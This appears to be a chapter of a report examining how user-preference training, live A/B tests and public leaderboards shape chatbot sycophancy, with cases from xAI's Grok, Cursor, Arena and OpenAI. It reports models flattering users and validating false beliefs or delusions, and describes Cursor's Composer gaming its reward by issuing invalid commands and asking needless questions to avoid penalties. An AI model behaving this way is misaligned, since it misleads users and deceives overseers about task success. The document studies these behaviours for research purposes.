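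The Decoder suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made Grok more eager to please. That is plausible, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them affirm more false beliefs. Gizmodo sent Grok 4.1 and ChatGPT 5.1 a message from a fictional parent who wanted to stop an adult child from transitioning, and found that Grok was eager to please while ChatGPT pushed back hard. But this was a single prompt, and on such a subject it's hard to tell eagerness to please from a political leaning.

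### Why the Grok figures are not proof

The two results together don't show that users rewarded Grok for agreeing with them. People judged whole replies, and xAI had changed much else about the model, including training it to make fewer factual errors when users ask for information. In xAI's example of a travel question, the old Grok gave nested lists of tips and the new one gave short descriptions, which many readers would prefer for reasons unrelated to flattery. Like OpenAI with HH, xAI reports no test that isolates the effect of agreeableness.

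The sycophancy test also covers very little of what people do with a chatbot. Suppose 5% of messages to Grok contain a mistaken claim, and Grok 4.1 goes along with 14 percentage points more of them than its predecessor did. The extra agreement would appear in 0.7% of comparisons. If Grok 4.1 won all of those instead of half, its win rate would rise by only 0.35 points, whereas its lead over an even split was 14.78 points. On these assumptions, nearly all of the preference came either from something other than agreement or from kinds of agreement the test doesn't cover, such as taking the user's side in a quarrel.

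The two results may have different baselines. The model card compares Grok 4.1 with Grok 4, but the live test compared it with "the previous production model in traffic", which xAI doesn't name. xAI's test of factual errors used a different model, Grok 4 Fast, as the baseline. If the live test did too, the rise from Grok 4's 7% doesn't show how much more sycophantic Grok 4.1 was than the model it beat.

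xAI also trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic, and reports that this worked. Presumably it means that the model would have been worse without the training, since the rate still rose well above Grok 4's. The published rise is therefore what remained after a correction, and the rest of the training may have pushed harder toward agreement than the figures suggest. It needn't have pushed very hard. Going from 7% to 23% multiplies the odds of agreeing by about four. In the formula for reinforcement learning, with a training strength of β = 10, an average reward gap of 0.14 in favour of agreeing replies would do that.

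Most of that reward for style probably came from AI judges, not users, which makes Grok 4.1 a doubtful example of commercial selection in the strict sense. xAI had an idea of a good personality, as OpenAI had an idea of nerdiness, and trained toward it. Users' preferences entered through the live comparison, and xAI doesn't say whether it would have held the model back if the old one had won. The case shows that a company can release a model that its users prefer to its predecessor by a wide margin, even though sycophancy rose about threefold on its own safety test. Unlike with HH, the company had measured the rise and published it.

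### The later Grok models

The increase did not last. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports that the next model the company tested in this way followed the user's wrong suggestion 4% of the time, or 3% when several copies of the model worked together. Both figures are lower than Grok 4's. By then, xAI had adopted a method like the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose. In xAI's method, a language model judges how serious a bad behaviour is, and training lowers the reply's reward accordingly.

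The table follows the measures through successive cards. The tests change along the way, so only the first three rows are roughly comparable.

| Model and date of card | Sycophancy test | Result | Honesty test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, as given in later cards | Wrong answer suggested by the user | 7% | MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Same | 19% with reasoning, 23% without | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
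| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Same | 4%, or 3% with several copies | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Drop in accuracy after a misleading message | 0.01% | MASK with new grading | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Same as Grok 4.5 | 0.04% | Same as Grok 4.5 | 1.90% |

A second test in the Grok 4.20 card had less encouraging results. xAI took real user messages and made two versions of each, from users with different beliefs. For a question about UFO sightings, one user believed that aliens are real and the other didn't. xAI then counted how often the model's answers to the two versions differed substantially. Grok 4's answers did so for 36% of the pairs, and Grok 4.20's for 35%, or 38% with several copies of the model. The training that nearly eliminated agreement with false claims barely changed this broader tendency to adapt answers to the user's beliefs.

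Some of that third may be harmless, since a believer and a sceptic can reasonably want different things explained. This test is still closer to how people use a chatbot, because its prompts come from real traffic. xAI didn't run it on Grok 4.1, so it can't show whether the model that users preferred was also worse by this measure. One other test, an automated audit, does include Grok 4.1. In that audit, Grok 4 validated a user's persistent delusions in 4% of the scenarios, Grok 4.1 in 8% and Grok 4.20 in 2%. The rate again rose with Grok 4.1 and then fell below its starting level, and xAI attributes the fall to its training against sycophancy.

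xAI now does business as SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) replaces the test by Sharma and colleagues with a new internal one, which measures how much the model's accuracy drops when the user supplies a misleading message. The drop is 0.01%, which is so close to zero that it means the test has become too easy to reveal much. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a drop of 0.04%, which is still negligible.

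SpaceXAI also changed how it graded honesty. It stopped counting answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, so the fall in the dishonesty rate from 27% to 0.67% doesn't show that Grok became forty times more honest. The rise to 1.90% in Grok 4.6 is a fairer comparison, because the model card gives both models' results on the same test.

Neither the Grok 4.5 card nor the Grok 4.6 card repeats the paired-beliefs test or the audit of delusions. The closest measure, in the Grok 4.5 card, compares the model's answers to opposing framings of a contentious question and finds bias in 20.4% of cases. The Grok 4.6 card omits that too. Grok's reported sycophancy falls almost to nothing across these documents, but the measures that had been hardest to improve were dropped.

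The company's target customers also changed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it pitched Grok 4.5 as a tool for coding and other work more than as a consumer chatbot. It trained the model partly on data from Cursor, a code editor whose maker it had acquired, and neither Grok 4.5 nor Grok 4.6 had reached its consumer apps when the cards came out. Programmers have more to lose from a model that agrees with their mistakes than someone grieving for a cat does, so commercial pressure may now push the company to make its models less agreeable. The cards can't separate the effect of this pressure from that of xAI's safety training.

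### Rare conversations and large averages

Grok's live test produced a single win rate for everything people asked, and such an average cannot show how often conversations go badly wrong. Anthropic has estimated how rare such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations held from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user, for instance by distorting their picture of reality, and for circumstances that make this more likely, such as the user being vulnerable.

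About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The potential for severe distortion of reality was rarer, at roughly one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Technical work such as software development made up about 40% of the traffic and carried very little risk, while riskier subjects made up a smaller share. Cases in which the harm seemed to have occurred were less common but followed a similar pattern.

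Conversations this rare would hardly affect the result of an A/B test. If one version of a chatbot got a thumbs-up in every conversation with severe potential for distorting reality, and another version got none, their overall approval rates would differ by 0.076 percentage points. With 500,000 rated conversations in each group, the standard error of the difference is up to 0.1 points, so even this extreme gap would be indistinguishable from noise. The test would not show the company whether its users like being misled in this way, and neither version would gain an advantage from it.

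Training on individual ratings is different, because a model can learn to behave differently with a few users, as Williams and colleagues' model did with the 2% who approved of harm. Anthropic's estimate puts the share of vulnerable users lower, at about 0.3%, but a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 300,000 with them each day. If those users tend to approve of answers that confirm a false belief, their thumbs-up ratings would reward such answers in training while every average the company watched stayed flat.

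### New versions every few hours

OpenAI released GPT-4o updates one to three months apart. Cursor releases new versions of its Tab model, which suggests what a programmer will type next, throughout the day. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a secondhand summary, gives the cycle as 1.5 to 2 hours.

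*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, September 2025) reported that the new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had far fewer to ignore. Tab became more restrained because Cursor penalised rejected suggestions, although selection on users' reactions is often assumed to make products more intrusive.

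Cursor later used a similar method on Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' work with the current version, turns the users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model's parameters, runs automated tests for serious regressions and releases the result. At that pace, a company could have released about 139 versions in the 29 days between GPT-4o's March and April 2025 updates.

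The gains were small by comparison. In A/B tests, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Replies also came 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the improvement, since Chai's users reacted to a single second of delay. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles these gains took, but they report that signals from real users are noisy and need very large batches of data, so a short cycle may bring only a small change.

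Unwanted behaviour still appeared, and in both of Cursor's examples Composer learned to avoid a bad score. In one, Cursor had at first discarded any case in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the second example, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. A user might have taken the questions for care. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention, but they were monitoring it, noticed the decline and changed the reward.

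Jackson and colleagues argue that live feedback makes such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just scores higher, but real users complain when their work doesn't get done. The researchers also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. That condition may be harder to meet for personal advice than for code. Programmers find out fairly soon whether code works, and Cursor usually has their reaction within an hour. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and may have wanted reassurance when they clicked thumbs-up.

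They also defend the speed of their releases. A model trained on replies that an older version wrote is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps, and frequent releases keep the data current. This is an advantage over occasional large updates like HH, but frequent releases depend on automated tests to catch problems, because a five-hour cycle leaves little time for experienced staff to talk to each version and say if it feels off.

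Cursor is exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations or kinds of work. Programmers at a bank may well need different things from programmers at a games studio. If a chatbot company adapted its model to groups of users in the same way, users who like flattery could get a more flattering model and users who dislike it a blunter one, while the company's average sycophancy score might not change.

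## Public leaderboards and the models built to win them

Companies keep most results of their live tests private, but anyone can see how voters rank a model on a public leaderboard. The best-known site, Chatbot Arena, grew out of a project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Its operators have released enough data for people to work out what wins votes besides a correct answer.

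### From votes to a ranking

Arena picks two unnamed models and shows a visitor their answers. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one answer is better, the two are tied or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Arena reveals the models' names after the vote, so reputation can't sway it.

Counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each chatbot a strength, π, and assumes that

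P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A regression finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, and Arena reports them on a scale like Elo's. The method can rank models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time. Multiplying them gives 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C in 69% of comparisons.

The calculation doesn't account for whether voters were right, so a vote from someone who checked the answer counts the same as one from someone who liked its opening compliment. However, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Chatbot Arena*, found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

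A high rank is valuable because investors and banks look at it. Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. The bank MUFG's briefing *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026) takes its list of top models directly from Arena. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

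Companies can also enter unreleased models in Arena under codenames, which LMArena says helps them learn what to release. By 2025 the site had run more than 300 such tests, compared with about 400 public models. For a company that acts on the results, Arena works much like an A/B test, except that the voters are Arena visitors, who may not be the company's customers.

### What the votes reward

In 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, wanted to know why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method called style control, which adds features of the answers to the regression:

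log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here β is a model's strength with the effect of style removed, each z is a scaled difference between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and each γ is the weight of that difference. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to these differences in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They used one of Google's Gemini models to sort each chatbot's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

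| Feature of the answer | Weight, 2024 | Weight, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | not included | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | not included | −0.003 |

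If z has the usual scaling, where one unit is one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 56% of votes, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. Increasing the number of lists by one standard deviation adds about five points.

These weights were large enough to reorder the middle of the ranking. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT stayed first. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case style control also removes some of the credit for substance.

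The effect of tone is harder to measure. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of about 98 Elo points, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues call the effect strong, but the regression weight on a very positive tone is only about an eighth of the weight on length, and less than a quarter even with the penalty for a neutral tone added. The raw win rates probably suggest a larger effect because they also reflect other traits of the models that write cheerfully. Those models may be newer, and they seem to write longer replies, since the weight on a very positive tone rises by half when length and formatting are removed from the regression.

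The sample replies that LMArena published show that a cheerful tone isn't the same as sycophancy either. The very positive one contains mild flattery, describing a question about James Dean's dog as "very specific and delightful". The very negative one is a blunt correction, telling a user that nobody has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. A sycophancy test would count that correction in the model's favour. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests like "Roast me". Some of those votes may also have gone to blunt corrections.

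In the preference data described earlier, Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of the pairs that differed. Other qualities count for more overall. The economist Elhadi Caoui used Arena votes to estimate how much people value different features of a model. He found that users like a positive tone, but he attributes 61% of the average user's gain from better models to intelligence, and 71% for coding. Voters' judgement of intelligence has limits, though. In a separate experiment, *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

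### Llama 4 Maverick

On the first weekend of April 2025, Meta released two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the downloadable version came 32nd when the site added it. AiNews noted that it trailed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all months older.

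The site's operators published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. In a statement quoted by Willison, they said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten their rules. Meta told TechCrunch that it experimented with many variants and that this one was "chat optimized". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on benchmark questions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules at the time did not forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

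Mark Zuckerberg was more candid a few weeks later, when he said in a podcast interview excerpted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to top the ranking, and that the released model had "no tuning for that at all".

Meta built the two Mavericks from the same family at the same time, so comparing them is the closest thing on record to a test of how far tuning for voters can change a model's ranking. Length and formatting explain only part of the gap. With style control, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, still far above the other version's 32nd place. Chen and colleagues report that it also dropped when they controlled for tone. A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog complained that nearly every reply opened by praising the user's question. Meta has never explained what the tuning involved, and it may have made the answers more useful as well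 as more charming.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private models on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the one for images. The researchers identified them by collecting random battles from January to March 2025. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Companies saw their private models' scores and could withdraw any version they liked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and started the study after suspecting that the site was showing them too rarely. They disclose this, but it gives them a stake in the findings.

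Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten versions whose true appeal to voters has a standard deviation of 20 Elo points, and a trial of about 1,200 votes adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 34 points above a typical version. On average, 20²/22.4², or 80%, of that lead reflects greater appeal to voters, and the rest is luck.

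| Versions tested | Expected lead of the best score | Lead left after many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 15 |
| 10 | 34 | 28 |
| 27 | 45 | 36 |

Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection. In their paper's summary, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in the main text they report a gain of about 50 from testing 20. These figures can't both be right, because testing more versions can't reduce the gain. In a real trial, they also entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

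Arena disputes most of this. It says its rules had allowed private tests since March 2024, and that any company could run as many as the site had room for. It points out that the scores of the identical models lie well within each other's margin of error. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as fresh votes arrive. That estimate is believable, since the formula above gives about 14 points for identical versions. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulated gain depends entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen.

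The two sides measure different things. Arena's 11-point figure is for identical versions, whose scores differ only by luck. Singh and colleagues assume that versions really differ, as a company's candidates usually do. Arena replies that a lasting gain must come from a better model, and that the site exists to help companies find their best model. But "better" here means better liked by voters. If a company tries 27 candidates, some plain and some gushing, and voters slightly prefer gushing, the gushing candidate will keep its lead when new votes come in.

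This kind of selection happens quickly. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model was first by the 21st. Singh and colleagues reasonably infer that Google was testing several versions at once.

Companies can also train models on data they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. They compared the copies with a Llama model of similar size on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

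| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at winning on Arena's prompts but no better at general knowledge. Arena objects, fairly, that no human voted in this experiment. The gain may also have little to do with style, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. But a bias in style can spread from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a significant preference for certain formats.

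### Rules and rankings in 2026

Arena no longer allows the method Meta used. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score before its public launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Scores from private testing stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed a company to choose the system prompt for its public entry, but the current policy omits that provision. Companies can still test several disguised versions and withdraw the lower-scoring ones. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three versions at a time, but Arena adopted neither.

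Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking added in July that is based on factual accuracy as well as preference, and one added in October that scores AI agents on faults such as claiming to have finished work they haven't. These give companies some reason to improve more than their models' appeal to voters, but neither measures whether a chatbot agrees with users' mistakes. AutoEvals, also added in July, ranks models with reward models built from millions of Arena votes. Such a reward model will tend to favour long, cheerful answers, as voters do, and a company with access to one could train its models to score well on it without waiting for visitors to vote.

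Voters still respond to things other than content. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage in these comparisons, which Arena now corrects for. Voters may have liked a consistent manner, or models may be better at continuing from replies by related models. Since 2025, Arena has also applied style control to its text leaderboard by default. This corrects for length and formatting, but a model can still gain from a cheerful tone or from agreeing with the user.

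### Entries and products

Pressure to rank well led Meta to tune a charming version of its model for the leaderboard, and the version developers downloaded lacked that tuning. A year later, MUFG still listed the leaderboard version as the second-best language model of April 2025.

The third model on that list is more troubling because it was a product that millions of people were using. It is listed as "Chat GPT 4o Latest (3-26)" and, judging by the date, is almost certainly GG, the late March update that Altman soon called too sycophantic. Grok 4.1 was also a fully deployed product. It rose from 33rd place to first in November 2025, while its score on xAI's sycophancy test got worse.

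Neither case proves that the leaderboard caused the flattery. OpenAI was training on its own users' choices long before GG, and xAI was comparing Grok's versions on live traffic. Both companies would have had a reason to favour an agreeable model even without Arena. The ranking probably reinforced that preference, as it may have done with the early versions of GPT-4o. Its separate effect on deployed models looks smaller than the effect of companies' own user data, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

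Arena's rule on identical models may increase that effect. In 2025 a company could enter a model tuned to charm Arena's voters and release a different one. Now it has to release the tuned model or lose its place on the leaderboard.

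## Company decisions after April 2025: user protest, growth targets and lawsuits

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that people found too flattering. In August it released a less flattering one, and other users demanded the old one back. Over the next fourteen months subscribers, rivals, bereaved families and regulators all put pressure on OpenAI over ChatGPT's persona, often in opposite directions. OpenAI's announcements and leaked memos show fairly well what the company did and when. Its reasons are harder to establish, because companies rarely say publicly that they acted for fear of a lawsuit.

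### GPT-5, a less flattering default

On 4 August 2025, three days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It also tracked whether they returned each day, week or month, the kind of measure on which HH had done so well. It admitted that GPT-4o had, in rare cases, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. ChatGPT would now suggest breaks during long sessions and would soon stop giving a verdict when someone asked whether to leave a boyfriend.

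GPT-5 became the default on 7 August. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. Staff had built new sycophancy tests and trained the model not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead it to do so. The test prompts were meant to provoke sycophancy, so 14.5% probably overstates how often GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary use. The change in training needn't have been drastic, because a small reward gap against such replies can cause a fall of that size.

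OpenAI added that reducing sycophancy "can come with reductions in user satisfaction". It said GPT-5 had brought other measurable gains, but not whether satisfaction had fallen this time. It is still unusual for a company to admit that its customers sometimes like the behaviour it is removing.

Users' reactions continued to influence the product. GPT-5 came with a router that sends each question either to a quick model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI continuously trained the router on which answers people preferred, when they switched models by hand, and whether answers were correct. This training could change which model answered, but not what either model tended to say.

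After the April rollback, OpenAI had promised people more control over how ChatGPT behaves. GPT-5 brought four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and OpenAI said that all four met its standard on sycophancy tests. This was a sensible division of labour: users could choose the persona while the company kept a limit on the sycophancy. (It didn't prevent every surprise. Nerd seems to be the personality, later called "Nerdy", that gave ChatGPT its goblins.)

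### The protest and the return of GPT-4o

When an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the older models. Willison noted that there was no notice period. Many users posted angry complaints on Reddit, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and "had this warmth and understanding that felt... human".

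OpenAI gave way to the protests in about a day. On 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August GPT-4o was in the menu by default for every paying customer, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users had to stay with GPT-5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025).

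In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman conceded that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how strongly users felt about GPT-4o's qualities. He also said that how attached people were made him uneasy. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links GPT-4o's return to customers leaving.

Eight days after saying that GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion and dependency, OpenAI was offering the model by default to all paying users. Paying doesn't protect users from dependency and may even be a sign of it. Restricting access to subscribers makes more sense as a way to keep revenue or limit the cost of running an extra model for hundreds of millions of people.

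In mid-August OpenAI also changed GPT-5's tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would now say things like "good question" and "great start" more often, and that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. OpenAI said it was responding to "feedback that it felt too formal before", as quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. Tangermann's headline and OpenAI's test results probably refer to different things, though they seem to contradict each other. A chatbot that says "good question" to everyone is flattering them slightly, but it may correct their mistakes as often as it did before.

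Experiments on other models give some reason to doubt that a model can easily be made warmer without becoming more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues' models tended to become less accurate when just asked to be warm. OpenAI's test may have shown that it avoided this, but outsiders have only the company's word, and a test built from April's failures may miss milder sycophancy.

### How many people the protest represented

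Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their social media posts and found two main sources of resistance. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others had formed a relationship with it. About 13% of the posts mentioned dependence for work and about 27% showed signs of attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. People gave the model names such as Rui and Hugh. One user wrote that "a lot of smart people are assholes" to explain why GPT-5's better test scores didn't interest them.

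Those figures come to roughly 190 and 400 posts. At least about 60% of the posts showed neither, so emotional attachment doesn't describe most of the protest. The percentages also don't apply to ChatGPT's users in general, because Lai studied people who were already objecting.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, collected 150 posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August. Users often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. This is good evidence that such bonds existed in more than one country, but the sample is small and covers only the two days after GPT-5's faulty launch. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman explained that the component that switches between models had failed for part of 7 August, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He also doubled the usage limits for Plus subscribers.

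Many critics had complained about these things. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, an ethnographic essay on the dispute, reports that they objected to GPT-5's general performance and to losing their choice of model. Altman and GPT-5's defenders seemed to attribute the whole reaction to emotional attachment. That explanation suits a company after a bad product launch, though Altman did admit the technical faults. OpenAI fixed the switching, raised the limits and restored GPT-4o within days of one another, so nobody can say which change calmed people down.

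A comparison by Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, comes closer to isolating the difference in manner. Its evaluators labelled each answer for qualities such as tone and emotional intelligence, then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale. They slightly preferred GPT-4o. Surge describes GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional", and its evaluators marked both down for sounding like a self-help pamphlet. Paid evaluators have no history with either model, so they could not miss GPT-4o as a long-time user would. Their slight preference is still a useful estimate of how a newcomer would choose.

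The 10,000 people who upvoted the Reddit post were about one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025. OpenAI gave a better measure of the committed group in January 2026, when it announced GPT-4o's retirement and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that means 0.1% of 800 million, it is 800,000 people, far more than ever posted under the hashtag. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so the share of subscribers who did so was higher, about 2% if one user in twenty pays.

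Even 2% is a small minority, but it was enough to change the product. In August, OpenAI reacted to people who cared strongly and could cancel. This is a different kind of selection from an A/B test on ratings, which gives someone who mildly prefers one answer the same weight as someone who would be heartbroken to lose the model. Protests come almost entirely from people with that stronger attachment.

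### Code Orange and code red

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley, by then head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The reporters' account relies on four employees who had access to OpenAI's internal messages.

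Daily use of ChatGPT depends on how many people use it and how often. Suppose 800 million people use it each week, on three days out of seven on average. That makes about 343 million users on a typical day, and a 5% increase would add another 17 million. If nobody new signed up, the average would have to rise from 3 days to 3.15, so about one user in seven would have to come back on one extra day each week. A team could achieve this with better answers, a friendlier manner or more reasons to drop in, and all three would count equally toward the target.

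OpenAI had some evidence that more frequent use isn't always good for people. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month while they used the chatbot daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. But it does make daily visits a doubtful sign of a healthy product.

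The users most at risk were too few to have supplied much of the growth. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety staff found that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.2 million people, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The target gave staff a reason to make ChatGPT more appealing to everyone else, and vulnerable users would get the resulting changes too.

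In mid-October Altman changed course on ChatGPT's persona. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and so could let ChatGPT behave like a friend again. Customers would soon be able to choose among personalities that included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and adults would be able to have erotic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* attributes the change to users who missed GPT-4o's friendliness. It also mentions a leaked strategy paper from early 2025 that described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction, so OpenAI already wanted ChatGPT to be good company before users protested.

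In early December, as Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to set other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues reported that he wanted staff to do so through "better use of user signals". Such signals had helped make GPT-4o popular.

Later models did not test worse, which suggests that the growth targets did not simply bring the old disposition back. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes research from the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2, released in the month of the code red, was substantially safer than GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 came out too soon after Altman's memo to be good evidence of the memo's effects, but the AI laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, was also less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy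 dependence. OpenAI seems to have pursued growth without losing its gains against sycophancy, at least in the kinds of conversation that researchers now test.

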